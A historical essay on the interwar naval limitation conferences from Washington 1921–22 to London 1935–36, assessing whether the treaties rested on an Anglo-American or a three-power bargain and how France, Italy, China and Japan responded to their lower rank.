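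The British historian Ian Nish doubted that there had been a "Washington system". He could not find the term in the British archives, and he saw no master plan behind a conference that governments had prepared in haste and secrecy. Iriye agreed that nobody had used the name at the time. He said it referred more to a state of mind, a willingness to cooperate, than to any explicit mechanism.

Capistrano wrote his thesis partly to answer Nish. He argues that Balfour did see the treaties as connected, and quotes a letter of 5 February 1922 in which Balfour called them "part of one connected whole". The negotiations had tied them together, since Japan would accept the naval ratio more readily if it had a freeze on fortifications and a Pacific pact to replace its British alliance, and the US Senate was unlikely to approve a pact with Japan while Japan held on to Shantung.

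The pandemic kept Capistrano out of the American and Japanese archives, so he relies mainly on British papers and may give Balfour too much credit as a mediator. But American evidence supports the main connection he draws, since Hughes told Katō he would discuss fortifications only as part of a general agreement.

Japan also proposed terms of its own. Shidehara Kijūrō, a Japanese delegate, struck the clause on reviving the alliance from Balfour's draft to satisfy the Americans. Hughes was pleased to have a Japanese draft because nobody could easily dismiss it as the product of Anglo-American collusion.

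It is less certain that the three powers agreed about China. Hattori asks how far they reached a consensus, and in particular whether Washington accepted Japan's special interests in Manchuria. Asada thinks the principles adopted at the conference implied acceptance, but Thomas Buckley found no document to support this. The powers could agree to a naval treaty without settling the question, but they had to settle it to build a lasting system of cooperation in East Asia.

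### Three rivals, or one dominant power

Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, treat the conference as a precedent for nuclear talks among the United States, Russia and China. They stress how hard it is to reconcile several great powers' demands in one negotiation. Limits that suit two powers can leave either of them exposed to the third.

Under the 1922 limits, Britain could have sent a battle fleet to the Pacific equal to Japan's 315,000 tons and kept 210,000 tons in Europe, more than the 175,000 allowed to France. If Japan had won a limit of 70 per cent of Britain's tonnage, matching its fleet would have left Britain only 157,500 tons in Europe, less than France. The dispute between Washington and Tokyo was therefore also about British security at home, and an Anglo-American agreement on parity could not have settled it.

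Yet the Maurers mainly argue that Britain and Japan came to terms because they feared what the United States would build if they refused. On this view, Washington was an American settlement that two weaker powers accepted. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly at first, but that if the others wanted a race, America would race. Austen Chamberlain, Britain's finance minister, thought the United States would win such a race because of its superior resources, and Katō had said much the same about Japan's chances. Adam Tooze, whom Maurer quotes in The National Interest, says American output overtook that of the whole British Empire in 1916.

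This best explains why the ratio never changed. Britain accepted it at once, and Japan pressed for a month without changing it. The American threat was also more credible than Congress's dislike of naval spending suggests. The Maurers point out that if Britain or Japan had wrecked the conference, Harding would have had a much stronger case for building warships, and Balfour warned Katō of this danger.

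American strength explains the rest of the treaty less well. Hughes said on 2 December that the United States could not keep making concessions beyond those in its opening plan, but within two weeks he had conceded both the *Mutsu* and the freeze. A government able to dictate terms would have had no reason to concede either, but Hughes needed Japan's signature and Katō knew this.

### Japan and the three tests

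Whether two powers or three agreed first depends on which term one takes as central. Britain had accepted 5:5:3 for all three navies while Japan was still asking for a larger share, so two powers seem to have settled the ratio and the third had to accept it. But Hughes, Balfour and Katō together settled almost everything else that made the ratio acceptable, including the final ceilings and the list of ships. They also agreed on the Pacific pact before anyone formally approached the French about joining it. Article XIX, the last piece of their bargain, bound only their three countries.

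To some extent, Japan signed terms it would not have chosen. Its navy had wanted 70 per cent, and many of its officers never accepted the lower figure. But its government obtained real changes to the text, and the United States and Britain also made concessions. Hughes accepted limits on American territory that he had expected the public to reject, and Balfour accepted shipbuilding costs that he did not want. Katō Tomosaburō told Tokyo that Anglo-American coercion was a fantasy. He was defending his own decision, but the concessions he obtained partly support his claim.

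The settlement depended on Japan staying in as much as on Britain or the United States doing so. In 1936, after Japan had walked out of the naval talks, Britain suggested renewing the freeze on fortifications as a separate agreement. Norman Davis, who chaired the State Department meeting recorded by Pell, called the freeze a link in a chain that Japan had already broken in several places. The American officials saw no reason to keep one part of the bargain with Japan when Japan had abandoned the rest, and they decided to reject the proposal.

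## What happened when Britain and America disagreed, and when they agreed in advance

If the Washington treaties rested on an Anglo-American bargain, later naval conferences should have succeeded when Britain and the United States agreed and failed when they did not. If Japan also belonged to the core, Anglo-American agreement should not have been enough once Japan wanted to leave. Three conferences allow a rough test. Britain and the United States quarrelled at Geneva in 1927, settled most of their differences before meeting in London in 1930, and were broadly on the same side when they met there again in 1935–36.

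### Geneva 1927: counting ships or counting tons

The 1922 treaty had capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies kept building them. In 1926, by Christopher Hall's figures, the British Empire had 63 cruisers built or under construction, Japan 43 and the United States 40. Britain was building eleven of the new 10,000-ton type with eight-inch guns, Japan six and the United States two. Congress wanted more cruisers, but President Calvin Coolidge wanted to save money, and in February 1927 he invited the other four signatories to a conference on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy would not limit more of their ships without a matching agreement on armies and air forces, and sent only observers.

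In 1926 Admiral Hilary Jones, Coolidge's senior naval adviser on disarmament, called on Admiral Beatty in London and reported that Beatty "unequivocally agreed" to extend the Washington ratios to every class of ship. Richard Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) suggests that Coolidge took this as Britain's promise of parity in cruisers. The two governments held no serious talks before the conference opened on 20 June, and each navy worked out its claims alone.

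The American plan would have extended the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers and limited Britain and the United States to 250,000 to 300,000 tons of them each. The Admiralty set its requirement in ships rather than tons, and wanted 70. Of these, 25 would accompany the battle fleet, at five cruisers for every three battleships, and 45 would guard trade. About 12 of the 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, which left roughly one cruiser for every 2,500 miles of sea route. By the same formula, the United States needed 47 cruisers and Japan 21.

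Christopher Hall doubts that the danger to British trade justified so many cruisers. Submarines had come close to starving Britain during the First World War, and the navy had needed destroyers to fight them. But the Admiralty treated its 45 cruisers for protecting trade as an absolute minimum, whatever other countries built, so American cuts could not bring the number down.

The delegations also disagreed about guns. Britain would accept a ratio for eight-inch cruisers but wanted all other new cruisers to carry six-inch guns, since otherwise every navy would build to the largest size allowed. The US Navy wanted long-range ships with heavy guns and intended to choose its own mix of cruisers within a total tonnage limit. Fanning quotes an American admiral who told a congressional committee that a six-inch cruiser's chances of victory against an eight-inch one "would be zero".

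On 5 July Jones raised the American offer to 400,000 tons, with the right to 25 large cruisers. The British wanted fifteen heavy cruisers and 55 light ones, which was too many for that tonnage. Fifteen ships of 10,000 tons would use 150,000 tons, leaving only about 4,500 tons for each light cruiser. With light cruisers of 6,000 tons, the lower of the two size limits that Britain proposed, the fleet would come to 480,000 tons. Frank Kellogg, the US Secretary of State, said that accepting the British figures would make his government a "laughing stock". Hugh Gibson, who led the American delegation, insisted on agreeing total tonnage before discussing numbers of ships, while William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, wanted his seventy ships agreed first.

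Japan tried to mediate. By 17 July its delegates and the British had worked out a compromise that allowed Britain and the United States 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each, and Japan 325,000. Britain and the United States could have twelve heavy cruisers each and Japan eight, and all three could keep some over-age ships. The American delegates advised Washington to reject it. In London Beatty objected that it gave Britain too few small cruisers, and he refused to accept American parity in every class. Tokyo's naval delegate had recommended accepting 65 per cent of the American figure, but Tokyo told him to hold out for 70. Japan finally suggested that all three keep to their existing building programmes until 1931, and Britain and the United States turned it down.

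At the last minute, Allen Dulles, the American delegation's legal adviser, proposed a compromise clause that would let any power that felt threatened by another's cruiser building recall the conference and, if that failed, leave the treaty at a year's notice. Lord Cecil, the second British delegate, wanted the Cabinet to accept an amended version. He threatened to resign if it made no concessions, while several of Churchill's allies threatened to resign if it made any. The Cabinet rejected the clause on 3 August, and the conference broke up the next day.

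The cruiser dispute was the immediate cause, but Fanning and Christopher Hall also blame the heads of government. Coolidge spent the summer in South Dakota and telegraphed that his delegates should state their position clearly and "let blame fall where may". Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin was preparing for a trip to Canada. The United States also had less to bargain with than in 1921, since it had no half-built battleships to scrap.

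Britain next tried an agreement with France. In 1928 the two governments proposed to limit only cruisers with guns above six inches and submarines above 600 tons, and Britain stopped objecting to France's trained army reserves. The limits would have restricted the cruisers the Americans wanted and left the British type unlimited. The United States refused, and in February 1929 Congress approved fifteen more cruisers. In two years British negotiators had reached understandings with Japan and then with France, but neither led to a treaty without the Americans.

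### The talks of 1929

Herbert Hoover, a Quaker who distrusted military solutions, became US president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald formed a minority Labour government in Britain that June.

In April Gibson had suggested that navies compare their ships with a "yardstick", a formula that would take account of age and guns as well as tonnage. A few large new cruisers could then equal more small or old ones, and each country could have the mix it wanted and still claim parity. Gibson told a British official that the formula was "ready in the President's safe", but there was no formula. American admirals doubted that anyone could calculate fighting value this way. They rejected an attempt at a formula by Henry Stimson, the new Secretary of State. In Christopher Hall's example, it equated 8,100 tons of heavy cruisers with 9,000 tons of light cruisers or 10,000 tons of destroyers. Hall concludes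 that the yardstick became a way to justify a settlement rather than a basis for one.

Charles Dawes, a former vice-president, arrived as American ambassador in June and went to see MacDonald in Scotland within days. In his first public speech he said that he would expect a commission of naval experts to fail, and that statesmen had to take charge. On 8 July MacDonald listed the points he considered settled. His list, one of the period's plainest descriptions of a two-power core, included parity between Britain and the United States and a commitment that the two would keep Japan, France and Italy informed "in ways which we can decide from time to time".

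They still had to agree on numbers. MacDonald came down to sixty cruisers for Britain in July and to fifty in August. Stimson wanted 23 heavy cruisers for the United States and later 21, but MacDonald held out for eighteen. He was worried about Japan's fleet rather than America's. Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American number, so 23 American ships would give it sixteen, and Britain planned to have only fifteen heavy cruisers. If the Americans had eighteen, Japan would have twelve or thirteen.

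Japan therefore influenced the Anglo-American bargain from outside. Fanning reports that Japan's ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told MacDonald that Japan would accept eighteen heavy cruisers for the United States and fifteen for Britain if it could have twelve. The 1930 treaty contained those numbers.

MacDonald crossed the Atlantic without naval advisers and spent about a week with Hoover in October, partly at the president's camp on the Rapidan river in Virginia. They made progress on destroyers and submarines but did not close the gap of three heavy cruisers. When Hoover proposed to exempt food ships from seizure in wartime, MacDonald refused to discuss it, which kept the old quarrel over blockade out of the naval talks. Britain issued invitations to a five-power conference on 7 October, while MacDonald was still in America. The French suspected a secret agreement. There was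 none, but the two men had narrowed their differences so far that they were likely to agree.

### London 1930

Britain and America settled their last difference two weeks after the conference opened in January 1930. MacDonald accepted eighteen American heavy cruisers, and the American delegates voted to give up the other three they had wanted. Most of their navy's senior officers disagreed, but Admiral William Pratt, the delegation's chief technical adviser, thought that a new, faster-firing six-inch gun had made light cruisers worth having. Jones filed a dissent and went home.

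The treaty of 22 April set these ceilings for the three largest navies:

| Class | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| All cruisers | 323,500 tons | 339,000 tons | 208,850 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
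| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

A small part of the yardstick remained in the treaty. The United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each of its last three heavy cruisers that it gave up. If it gave up all three, it would have fifteen heavy cruisers and 339,000 tons in total, the same as Britain.

Japan bargained over the terms the other two had arranged. It wanted 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the Americans offered 60. Senator David Reed, an American delegate, and Matsudaira reached a compromise based on the building schedule. Japan formally accepted 60 per cent, and the United States agreed not to finish its sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 or its eighteenth before 1938. Until 1936 Japan would have 108,400 tons to at most 150,000 American tons, a ratio of 72 per cent. Since the treaty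 expired at the end of 1936, Japan would have the ratio it wanted for most of the treaty's life, and could reopen the question before the last American ships were ready. It also won 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines.

France and Italy signed the treaty but not the part that contained these ceilings, because Italy insisted on equality with France and France refused. They agreed to extend the freeze on new battleships to 1936, except for ships that the 1922 treaty already allowed them to build. Stimson had considered a treaty with Britain alone if the French held out. A treaty that also included Japan was a better result, but it set a fixed limit on Britain's cruisers and destroyers while France and Italy had none.

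Article 21, the "escalator clause", dealt with this danger. If one of the three powers thought that an outside power's naval building threatened its security, it could exceed its ceiling after telling the other two how much more it needed and why. They could then increase their fleets in proportion. An alarmed government could therefore build more and stay in the treaty, whereas Dulles's clause of 1927 would have led it towards leaving.

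The clause let Britain, the United States and Japan go ahead without France and Italy, but it also gave France and Italy some power over an agreement they had refused to join. A large French building programme could lead Britain to raise its ceiling, and the United States and Japan could then raise theirs. Rivalry in the Mediterranean might therefore restart naval building in the Pacific.

### London 1935–36

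Japan's notice of December 1934 meant that all limits on fleet size would lapse two years later. When preliminary talks began earlier that year, Britain had again wanted about seventy cruisers, while President Franklin Roosevelt had wanted every navy to shrink by a fifth. Britain and the United States drew together when Japan demanded a "common upper limit", which would have allowed it a fleet as large as either of theirs.

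The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. The other powers rejected the common upper limit, and Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty on 25 March. Italy, which was under League of Nations sanctions for invading Ethiopia, stayed out until 1938.

The new treaty limited the size of ships and guns, stopped the building of heavy cruisers until 1943 and required each government to announce its construction programme in advance. It did not limit the number of ships or total tonnage. In separate letters, Britain and the United States confirmed parity and promised not to compete with each other, so their understanding outlasted the wider treaty system.

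Even the limits on size depended on Japan. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches only if Japan accepted the same rule by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit went back to 16 inches. In 1938 the signatories raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because they suspected, correctly, that Japan was building larger ones. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, writes that the Japanese began designing the 72,000-ton *Yamato* class in 1934 and laid down the first ship in 1937, when no treaty bound them.

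Some historians think Britain and the United States should have abandoned the system sooner. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022) quotes John Maurer, who says they made "a serious strategic blunder" by trying to prolong it when they should have rearmed. Hoffman replies that the treaties did not keep the American fleet small. Between 1923 and 1932 Congress approved fewer ships than the treaties allowed, and Japan's own building fell to a post-war low in 1930–31 under a government that respected the limits. Hoffman's argument is strong for those years. Maurer's criticism applies better after 1934, when Japan had given notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, although by then the United States had begun to rebuild its fleet.

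### Comparing the four conferences

| Conference | Did Britain and the United States agree? | Who signed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 1921–22 | Yes, on parity, within days of the opening | All five powers | Limits on battleships and carriers until the end of 1936 |
| Geneva 1927 | No | Nobody | No limits, only some technical points for later talks |
| London 1930 | Mostly, before it opened | All five, but only Britain, the United States and Japan accepted the main new limits | Those limits until the end of 1936 |
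| London 1935–36 | Largely | Britain, the United States and France, with Italy joining in 1938 | Limits on size and guns, and advance notice, until the war |

The best evidence that naval limits depended on Anglo-American agreement comes from comparing 1927 with 1930. In both years Japan was willing to negotiate, and France and Italy stayed outside the cruiser limits. The main difference was that in 1930 Britain and the United States had reached an understanding beforehand, and that year's talks produced a treaty. Their understanding held until 1936, but Japan changed its position and the limits on fleet size ended. Anglo-American agreement therefore looks necessary, but it was not sufficient.

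The comparison also supports the three-power reading. London in 1930 was closer to a two-power core than Washington had been, because Britain and the United States did most of their bargaining before the others arrived. It still depended on Japan, however. The 1930 limits survived without France and Italy, but nobody could replace those limits once Japan had left.

The case that Anglo-American agreement was necessary rests on a single failure, at Geneva, and agreement was not the only thing that had changed by 1930. Hoover and MacDonald both badly wanted a treaty, as Coolidge and Baldwin had not. Their determination may explain both their agreement and the success of the conference, in which case the agreement mattered less than it seems. They had also learned from Geneva to negotiate before the conference and to give admirals a secondary role. Japan had a new reason to cooperate, since according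 to Fanning its government needed Western loans to return to the gold standard.

Japanese politics changed even more between 1930 and 1936. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, party government ended in 1932, and naval officers who had opposed the treaties gained control of policy. A government like that of 1930 might have stayed in the talks in 1936 on similar terms. But agreements between Britain and the United States may also have helped the treaties' opponents win the argument in Tokyo, and four conferences are too few to separate the two explanations. Even if Japan had stayed, low ceilings might have been hard to keep, because Germany was rebuilding its navy and this gave Britain a new reason to want more ships.

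## How France, Italy and Japan took their lower rank

The Washington ratios could leave a country less able to defend itself, mark it publicly as a lesser power, or both. France gave up almost none of the ships its navy planned to build, yet many French politicians felt humiliated. Italy accepted the same small allowance and considered it a victory. Many Japanese naval officers believed their country had lost both safety and standing, and their revolt ended the limits on fleet size.

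### France: a battle fleet it did not plan to build

The First World War left the French navy weaker than in 1914. *The French Navy and the Washington Conference* (White, 1969) describes obsolete ships, low morale and an underfunded ministry, largely because the army had taken the available resources. The French delegates nevertheless came to Washington expecting parity with Japan, according to *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic*. Before the war the French fleet had been larger than Japan's, and France still had the world's second-largest empire.

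The French navy had more pressing needs than battleships. Joel Blatt's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer uses naval records to show that its main wartime task would be to protect the ships carrying colonial troops from North Africa to France. The navy expected the threat to come from Italy or Germany. It already had a 25 per cent lead over Italy in battleships but thought it was short of cruisers. In September 1920, more than a year before the conference, the naval staff saw no urgent need to build the largest ships.

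Hughes offered France 175,000 tons of capital ships on 15 December 1921. Admiral Ferdinand de Bon, the chief French naval expert, asked for 350,000 tons, so that France could replace ten battleships over twenty years at 35,000 tons each.

The British helped set the tonnage that the United States offered France. American experts had at first given France the same tonnage as Japan, but the British wanted a fleet equal to the Japanese and French fleets combined. With 175,000 tons for France, those two fleets would total 490,000 tons, less than Britain's 525,000. With 350,000, they would total 665,000. Brian Sullivan, in his chapter on Italy in the same volume, writes that Theodore Roosevelt Jr and Admiral Beatty agreed on the lower figure and expected the French to object violently. The United States and Britain settled the rank of France and Italy before presenting it to them, which is better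 evidence for a two-power core than anything in the talks with Japan.

On 16 December Hughes bypassed the French delegation and wrote to Aristide Briand, the prime minister, who had left Washington in November. He warned that the whole agreement now depended on France and Italy accepting their figures. He argued that France would gain from the cuts in the larger navies and should repair its war damage before building battleships. The United States was also France's main creditor, and Blatt reads the letter as a thinly veiled financial threat. Briand accepted two days later, on condition that the ratio did not apply to lighter ships. He said parliament would bring down his government if he gave way on those too.

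Briand's ministers and admirals met on 26 December to settle what France would insist on. Paul Doumer, the finance minister, asked whether the navy really intended to build the 330,000 tons of light surface ships and 90,000 tons of submarines that it was demanding. Gabriel Guist'hau, the navy minister, called these tonnages indispensable, but said he would not "spend one centime" on the 175,000 tons of capital ships. France had nearly wrecked the conference over capital ships. Briand regretted that nobody had told him Guist'hau's view earlier, because he could have traded battleships for lighter ships in Washington.

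The quarrel over submarines was about real forces, since the prospect of 90,000 tons of French submarines across the Channel alarmed the British. On 22 December Hughes asked the French whom they meant to use submarines against. Albert Sarraut, then leading the French delegation, asked in return whom the Americans and British meant to use their battleships against, at 525,000 tons each. France kept to its figure, and the plan to limit auxiliary ships failed. A separate Washington treaty restricted submarine attacks on merchant ships, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it.

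France remained free to build the fleet it had planned. By Blatt's figures, its naval programmes from 1924 to 1934 totalled about 350,000 tons, mostly in lighter ships. The navy privately called it an "error" to think that France had made grave sacrifices at Washington.

France did lose prestige, however. At the opening session the organisers seated the French among the delegations of the British Dominions, a mistake they quickly corrected. Hughes then kept France out of the decisive talks for a month, and even moderate conservatives considered parity with Italy an indignity. The nationalist writer Charles Maurras called the conference a second Trafalgar. Raymond Poincaré, a former president, said that Briand had come home with an empty suitcase. Discontent over the conference helped bring down Briand's government in January 1922, and Poincaré replaced him.

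Poincaré knew the treaty did not obstruct French naval plans. He delayed it, attached a declaration that the ratios did not reflect France's maritime interests, and then won large majorities for it in parliament in July 1923. The delay and the declaration let deputies protest about rank while accepting the limits.

Blatt concludes that France lost little at Washington except prestige. This is convincing for ships, but France also had a security grievance that a battleship ratio could not settle. In 1919 Britain and the United States had promised to defend it against Germany, and the promise had lapsed. Blatt suggests that France might have accepted limits on its submarines and light ships if the two countries had jointly offered to renew the promise. Lloyd George discussed such an exchange with Briand and Poincaré but offered too little.

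In June 1935 Britain angered France again by signing a naval agreement with Germany without consulting the French. The agreement overrode the limits in the Treaty of Versailles and allowed Germany 35 per cent of British tonnage. Under the 1922 ceiling for capital ships, that came to 183,750 tons, more than France's allowance.

### Italy: equality as a prize

Italy came to Washington with the weakest of the five navies. Counting ships under construction, its fleet totalled 351,000 tons in the autumn of 1921, and the French fleet 449,000. Italian admirals wanted equality with France, but ministers thought this unrealistic. The ministers hoped for 90 per cent of the French figure and would have accepted 80.

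The gap in battleships was wider. Italy had five dreadnoughts displacing 112,900 tons in total, while France had seven displacing 164,500 and five unfinished battleships it might have completed. Sullivan estimates that in a building race France would have had eleven or twelve battleships by the mid-1920s and Italy six at best. The treaty instead gave Italy the same ceiling as France, and Sullivan judges that Italy gained more from the conference than any other country.

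Equal fleets would also have been worth more to Italy than to France. The American naval commentary of April 1922 reprinted by Teaching American History pointed out that Spain and Portugal separate France's Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts, while Italy's two coasts lie close together. France therefore had to divide its fleet or risk leaving one coast exposed. It also had colonies in Asia and the Pacific to protect.

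The Italians obtained naval parity with France in two ways. Admiral Alfredo Acton, their naval adviser, told the Americans that parity would keep the French fleet small, and told the British that it would keep France weak in the Mediterranean. According to Sullivan, Carlo Schanzer, the head of the delegation, offered Briand a deal in which Italy would stop pressing for cuts in the French army if France accepted parity, and threatened to embarrass France in front of the American public if it did not.

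Briand recalled instead that the Italians asked whether he would object if they requested the same figure as France for capital ships. He consulted de Bon, who saw no harm in it as long as lighter ships remained a separate question. In both versions, Briand accepted equality in capital ships. But Schanzer believed he had won parity in every class of ship, while the French believed they had conceded a number that Italy could not afford to reach.

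Schanzer and his civilian colleagues also wanted American help with Italy's war debts, and were willing to give up other marks of rank to get it. When Rome told Schanzer to ask for a place in the Four-Power Treaty for reasons of prestige, he thought the idea foolish, because the Americans and British would refuse and Italy would have annoyed them for nothing. The talks ended before the matter had to be settled. In 1925 Italy and the United States agreed to spread the debt over 62 years at 0.4 per cent interest, and within four days the Morgan bank lent the Italian government $100 million.

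Some critics call the Italian success hollow, because France set little value on battleships and remained free to outbuild Italy in everything else. This criticism is only partly right, given what the two countries later built. Between February 1922 and June 1940 France laid down or rebuilt 775,000 tons of warships. Italy laid down or rebuilt 672,000 tons, 87 per cent of the French total, although its national income was only about 60 per cent as large by 1937. The treaty made this possible but did not cause it. Benito Mussolini, who took power in October 1922, taxed Italians heavily to pay for the ships.

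Equality between France and Italy then became an obstacle to any further agreement. France had accepted it at Washington assuming that Italy's fleet would remain smaller, so promising equal tonnage in cruisers and submarines would have been a real concession. Italy insisted on the same equality it had in battleships. The two governments failed to agree at London in 1930 and kept trying afterwards.

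By March 1932 France and Italy were making their fourth attempt since that conference, according to a London press report, *France's Offer to Italy*. France would offer parity only in the Mediterranean. It wanted extra squadrons for the Pacific and other distant possessions, and more in the Atlantic and North Sea to match the fleet that Germany could keep under the Treaty of Versailles. The German fleet could have 108,000 tons of active ships, so France was asking for a lead of at least that much over Italy. A French planner could call this equality where the two navies would actually fight, but an Italian planner could reply that the Atlantic squadron might sail through Gibraltar into the Mediterranean.

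The dispute between France and Italy over parity did more harm than France's wounded pride. It kept both navies out of the main limits of 1930 and gave Britain a reason to insist on the right to exceed its own. The 1930 limits still lasted until the end of 1936.

### China: present at the table, with little to bargain with

China had even less power at Washington than France or Italy. The other powers had no interest in limiting its fleet, and they had come partly to discuss its territory and trade. Akira Iriye, quoted by Capistrano, called China's internal problems "only a minor part" of the conference. In Iriye's view, the powers chiefly wanted to redefine their relations with one another, and China mattered because they were agreeing to limit their expansion there.

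Besides the return of Shantung, China gained some concrete concessions. Britain announced that it would give up Weihaiwei, a leased port on the Shantung coast. The powers agreed to close most of their post offices in China and to let it collect somewhat more in customs duties.

The powers refused the Chinese delegates' main demand, control over their country's own laws and taxes. Older treaties held Chinese import duties to about 5 per cent, so the government could neither protect its industries nor raise much money from trade. The powers left any larger increase to a later conference and did not give China the right to set its own tariff. Foreigners kept their exemption from Chinese courts while a commission studied the question. Japan also kept most of the rights in Manchuria that it had forced China to grant in 1915. According to the American naval commentary written at the time, Chinese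 hopes of political and economic independence had proved exaggerated.

China could not end the naval treaty, so its resentment did not directly threaten the ratios. But it threatened the wider Washington system, which required Chinese governments to keep accepting restrictions that a growing nationalist movement rejected. Iriye counts the Chinese nationalists' campaign of 1928–31 among several attempts to replace the order made at Washington. In 1931 Japan broke the Nine-Power Treaty by seizing Manchuria, and the other signatories did not force it to withdraw.

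The dispute over China continued after the naval limits ended. On 7 December 1941 the Japanese ambassador handed the Americans a note breaking off negotiations, in which Japan described the "Nine Power Treaty structure" as the chief cause of East Asia's predicament.

### Japan: the revolt inside the navy

Admiral Katō Tomosaburō's bargain of 1921 divided the Japanese navy. Officers in the Navy Ministry, whom historians call the treaty faction, generally shared his view that Japan could not afford an arms race with the United States. The fleet faction was based in the Naval General Staff, which planned for war. Its leader, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, had opposed the 60 per cent ratio in Washington.

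Katō Kanji wanted, on strategic grounds, the 70 per cent that the navy had long regarded as its minimum. But he considered even that a concession, because as a nationalist he held that every sovereign state was entitled to equal armaments. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, he shouted in tears that war with America had begun.

Katō Tomosaburō's opponents controlled Japanese naval policy for most of the 1920s. He became prime minister in 1922 but died the next year, and no other admiral had his authority. A revised defence policy of 1923 dropped his principle of avoiding war with the United States. But *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025) notes that as late as September 1928, a naval committee on arms limitation reported that the Washington treaty had benefited Japan.

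The London treaty of 1930 turned the dispute into a constitutional crisis. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, opposed the compromise on cruisers, while Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi feared an arms race that Japan could not win. Emperor Hirohito told Hamaguchi to make every effort to conclude the treaty, and the cabinet approved it. The argument led to a fistfight within the Japanese delegation in London, according to the U.S. Naval Institute article.

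The treaty's opponents then claimed that the cabinet had violated the emperor's right of supreme command. The 1889 constitution combined an elected assembly with extraordinary powers for the emperor, the armed services and the cabinet, as *The Breakdown in Democracy in 1930s Japan* explains. The emperor commanded the army and navy, and the chiefs of staff advised him on operations without going through ministers. He also set their peacetime size, but the constitution did not make clear whose advice he should take on this. Katō Kanji's side argued that fleet size was a matter of command, so the cabinet could not settle it against the naval staff's advice. Hamaguchi's side treated it as a matter of policy and finance, and therefore for the cabinet to decide.

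Most newspapers supported Hamaguchi, and in June 1930 a crowd at Tokyo Station cheered the returning negotiators. The Privy Council still had to approve the treaty, and he needed the help of the emperor and the last surviving elder statesman to get it through. Six weeks after the council approved it, a nationalist gunman shot Hamaguchi, who died of the wound in 1931.

Although the fleet faction lost the vote, it later gained control of the navy. In May 1932 young naval officers and army cadets murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi. Much of the public treated them as heroes, and courts gave them light sentences. The vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, an ally of Katō Kanji, argued that giving the staff more power over the ministry would help calm such officers. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, forced out senior officers who had supported the treaties. Japan gave notice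 of withdrawal in December 1934.

### Did denied status drive Japan out?

Steven Ward, a political scientist, thinks denied status helps to explain why Japan turned against the post-war order. In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), he argues that a rising power may go from seeking a larger share within the existing order to rejecting that order altogether when its people conclude that the leading powers will never accept it as an equal. Ward calls this condition "status immobility".

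He also explains how resentment can change policy, according to *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, 2019), a collection of reviews of the book. Each new rebuff makes cooperation harder to defend in public and strengthens the hardliners' argument. Moderate leaders may then change their minds, give in to the hardliners to stay in office, or lose office to them. The last two happened in Japan.

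In 1919 the other powers kept Japan's proposed racial equality clause out of the League of Nations Covenant, and in 1924 the US Congress banned Japanese immigration. Rohan Mukherjee, in *Ascending Order* (2022), treats the ban as a betrayal of the sacrifices Japan had made to stay among the leading powers. He argues that it convinced many moderates that the West would never regard Japan as an equal, and so strengthened the opponents of the naval treaties.

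In November 1934 Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, told the American diplomat Norman Davis that hostility to the naval ratio really came from the American immigration law, which Japanese people saw as an attempt to brand them an inferior race. President Roosevelt called this "nothing more or less than a smoke screen". Matsudaira had negotiated the cruiser compromise of 1930, six years after the law passed.

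That delay is the main difficulty for the status explanation. Japan signed the Washington treaty less than three years after its racial equality proposal was defeated. It went willingly to Geneva three years after the immigration law, and signed another unequal treaty in 1930. Oh argues that concern for status helped to keep Japan in the system during those years. Its leaders wanted a place beside Britain and the United States and were willing to accept a smaller fleet to get it. The share of government spending that went to armaments also fell, from 47.8 per cent in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930.

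Oh thinks the Depression broke this consensus. Hamaguchi's government had promised that disarmament, tight budgets and a return to the gold standard would bring prosperity and respect. When the economy collapsed in 1930–31, voters and officers blamed all these policies, including the naval treaties. Ward himself accepts that the Depression and the invasion of Manchuria arose mostly from causes other than status.

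Japan's conquest of Manchuria further weakens Ward's case. He sees Japan's departure from the League as a response to apparent racial exclusion, but Oh cites evidence that Japanese leaders made the final decision to leave only in February 1933, when their army invaded the Chinese province of Rehe and they expected sanctions. On that evidence, they left mainly to protect the conquest. It had also put Japan in open conflict with the principles of the Nine-Power Treaty, so Japan had less to gain from friendship with Britain and the United States.

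Naval strategy gave Japan another reason to leave. American and Japanese planners would have disagreed about the ratio even without prejudice on either side, because both thought it could decide a war in the Pacific. For years the Americans built fewer ships than the treaties allowed, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to theirs than the ratio implied. Roosevelt began to make up the shortfall in 1933, and in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred new ships, which meant that the American lead would grow if Japan stayed in the treaties.

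In the H-Diplo collection, Kanti Bajpai's broader objection to Ward's method is that the rising powers in his case studies also wanted territory, trade and military strength. Ward admits he cannot say how much status mattered compared with these aims. Bajpai also wanted more evidence from the time about what leaders felt and how they reasoned.

Status helps explain why Japan demanded full equality in 1934. The navy had calculated that it needed 70 per cent, but Matsudaira rejected any level below equality, saying it would perpetuate naval inferiority. Equality also had a military use, since equal tonnage would have made Japan stronger near home, where the British and American fleets would have had to operate far from their main bases. Officers who wanted to be rid of the treaties may also have chosen equality because they expected Britain and the United States to refuse it.

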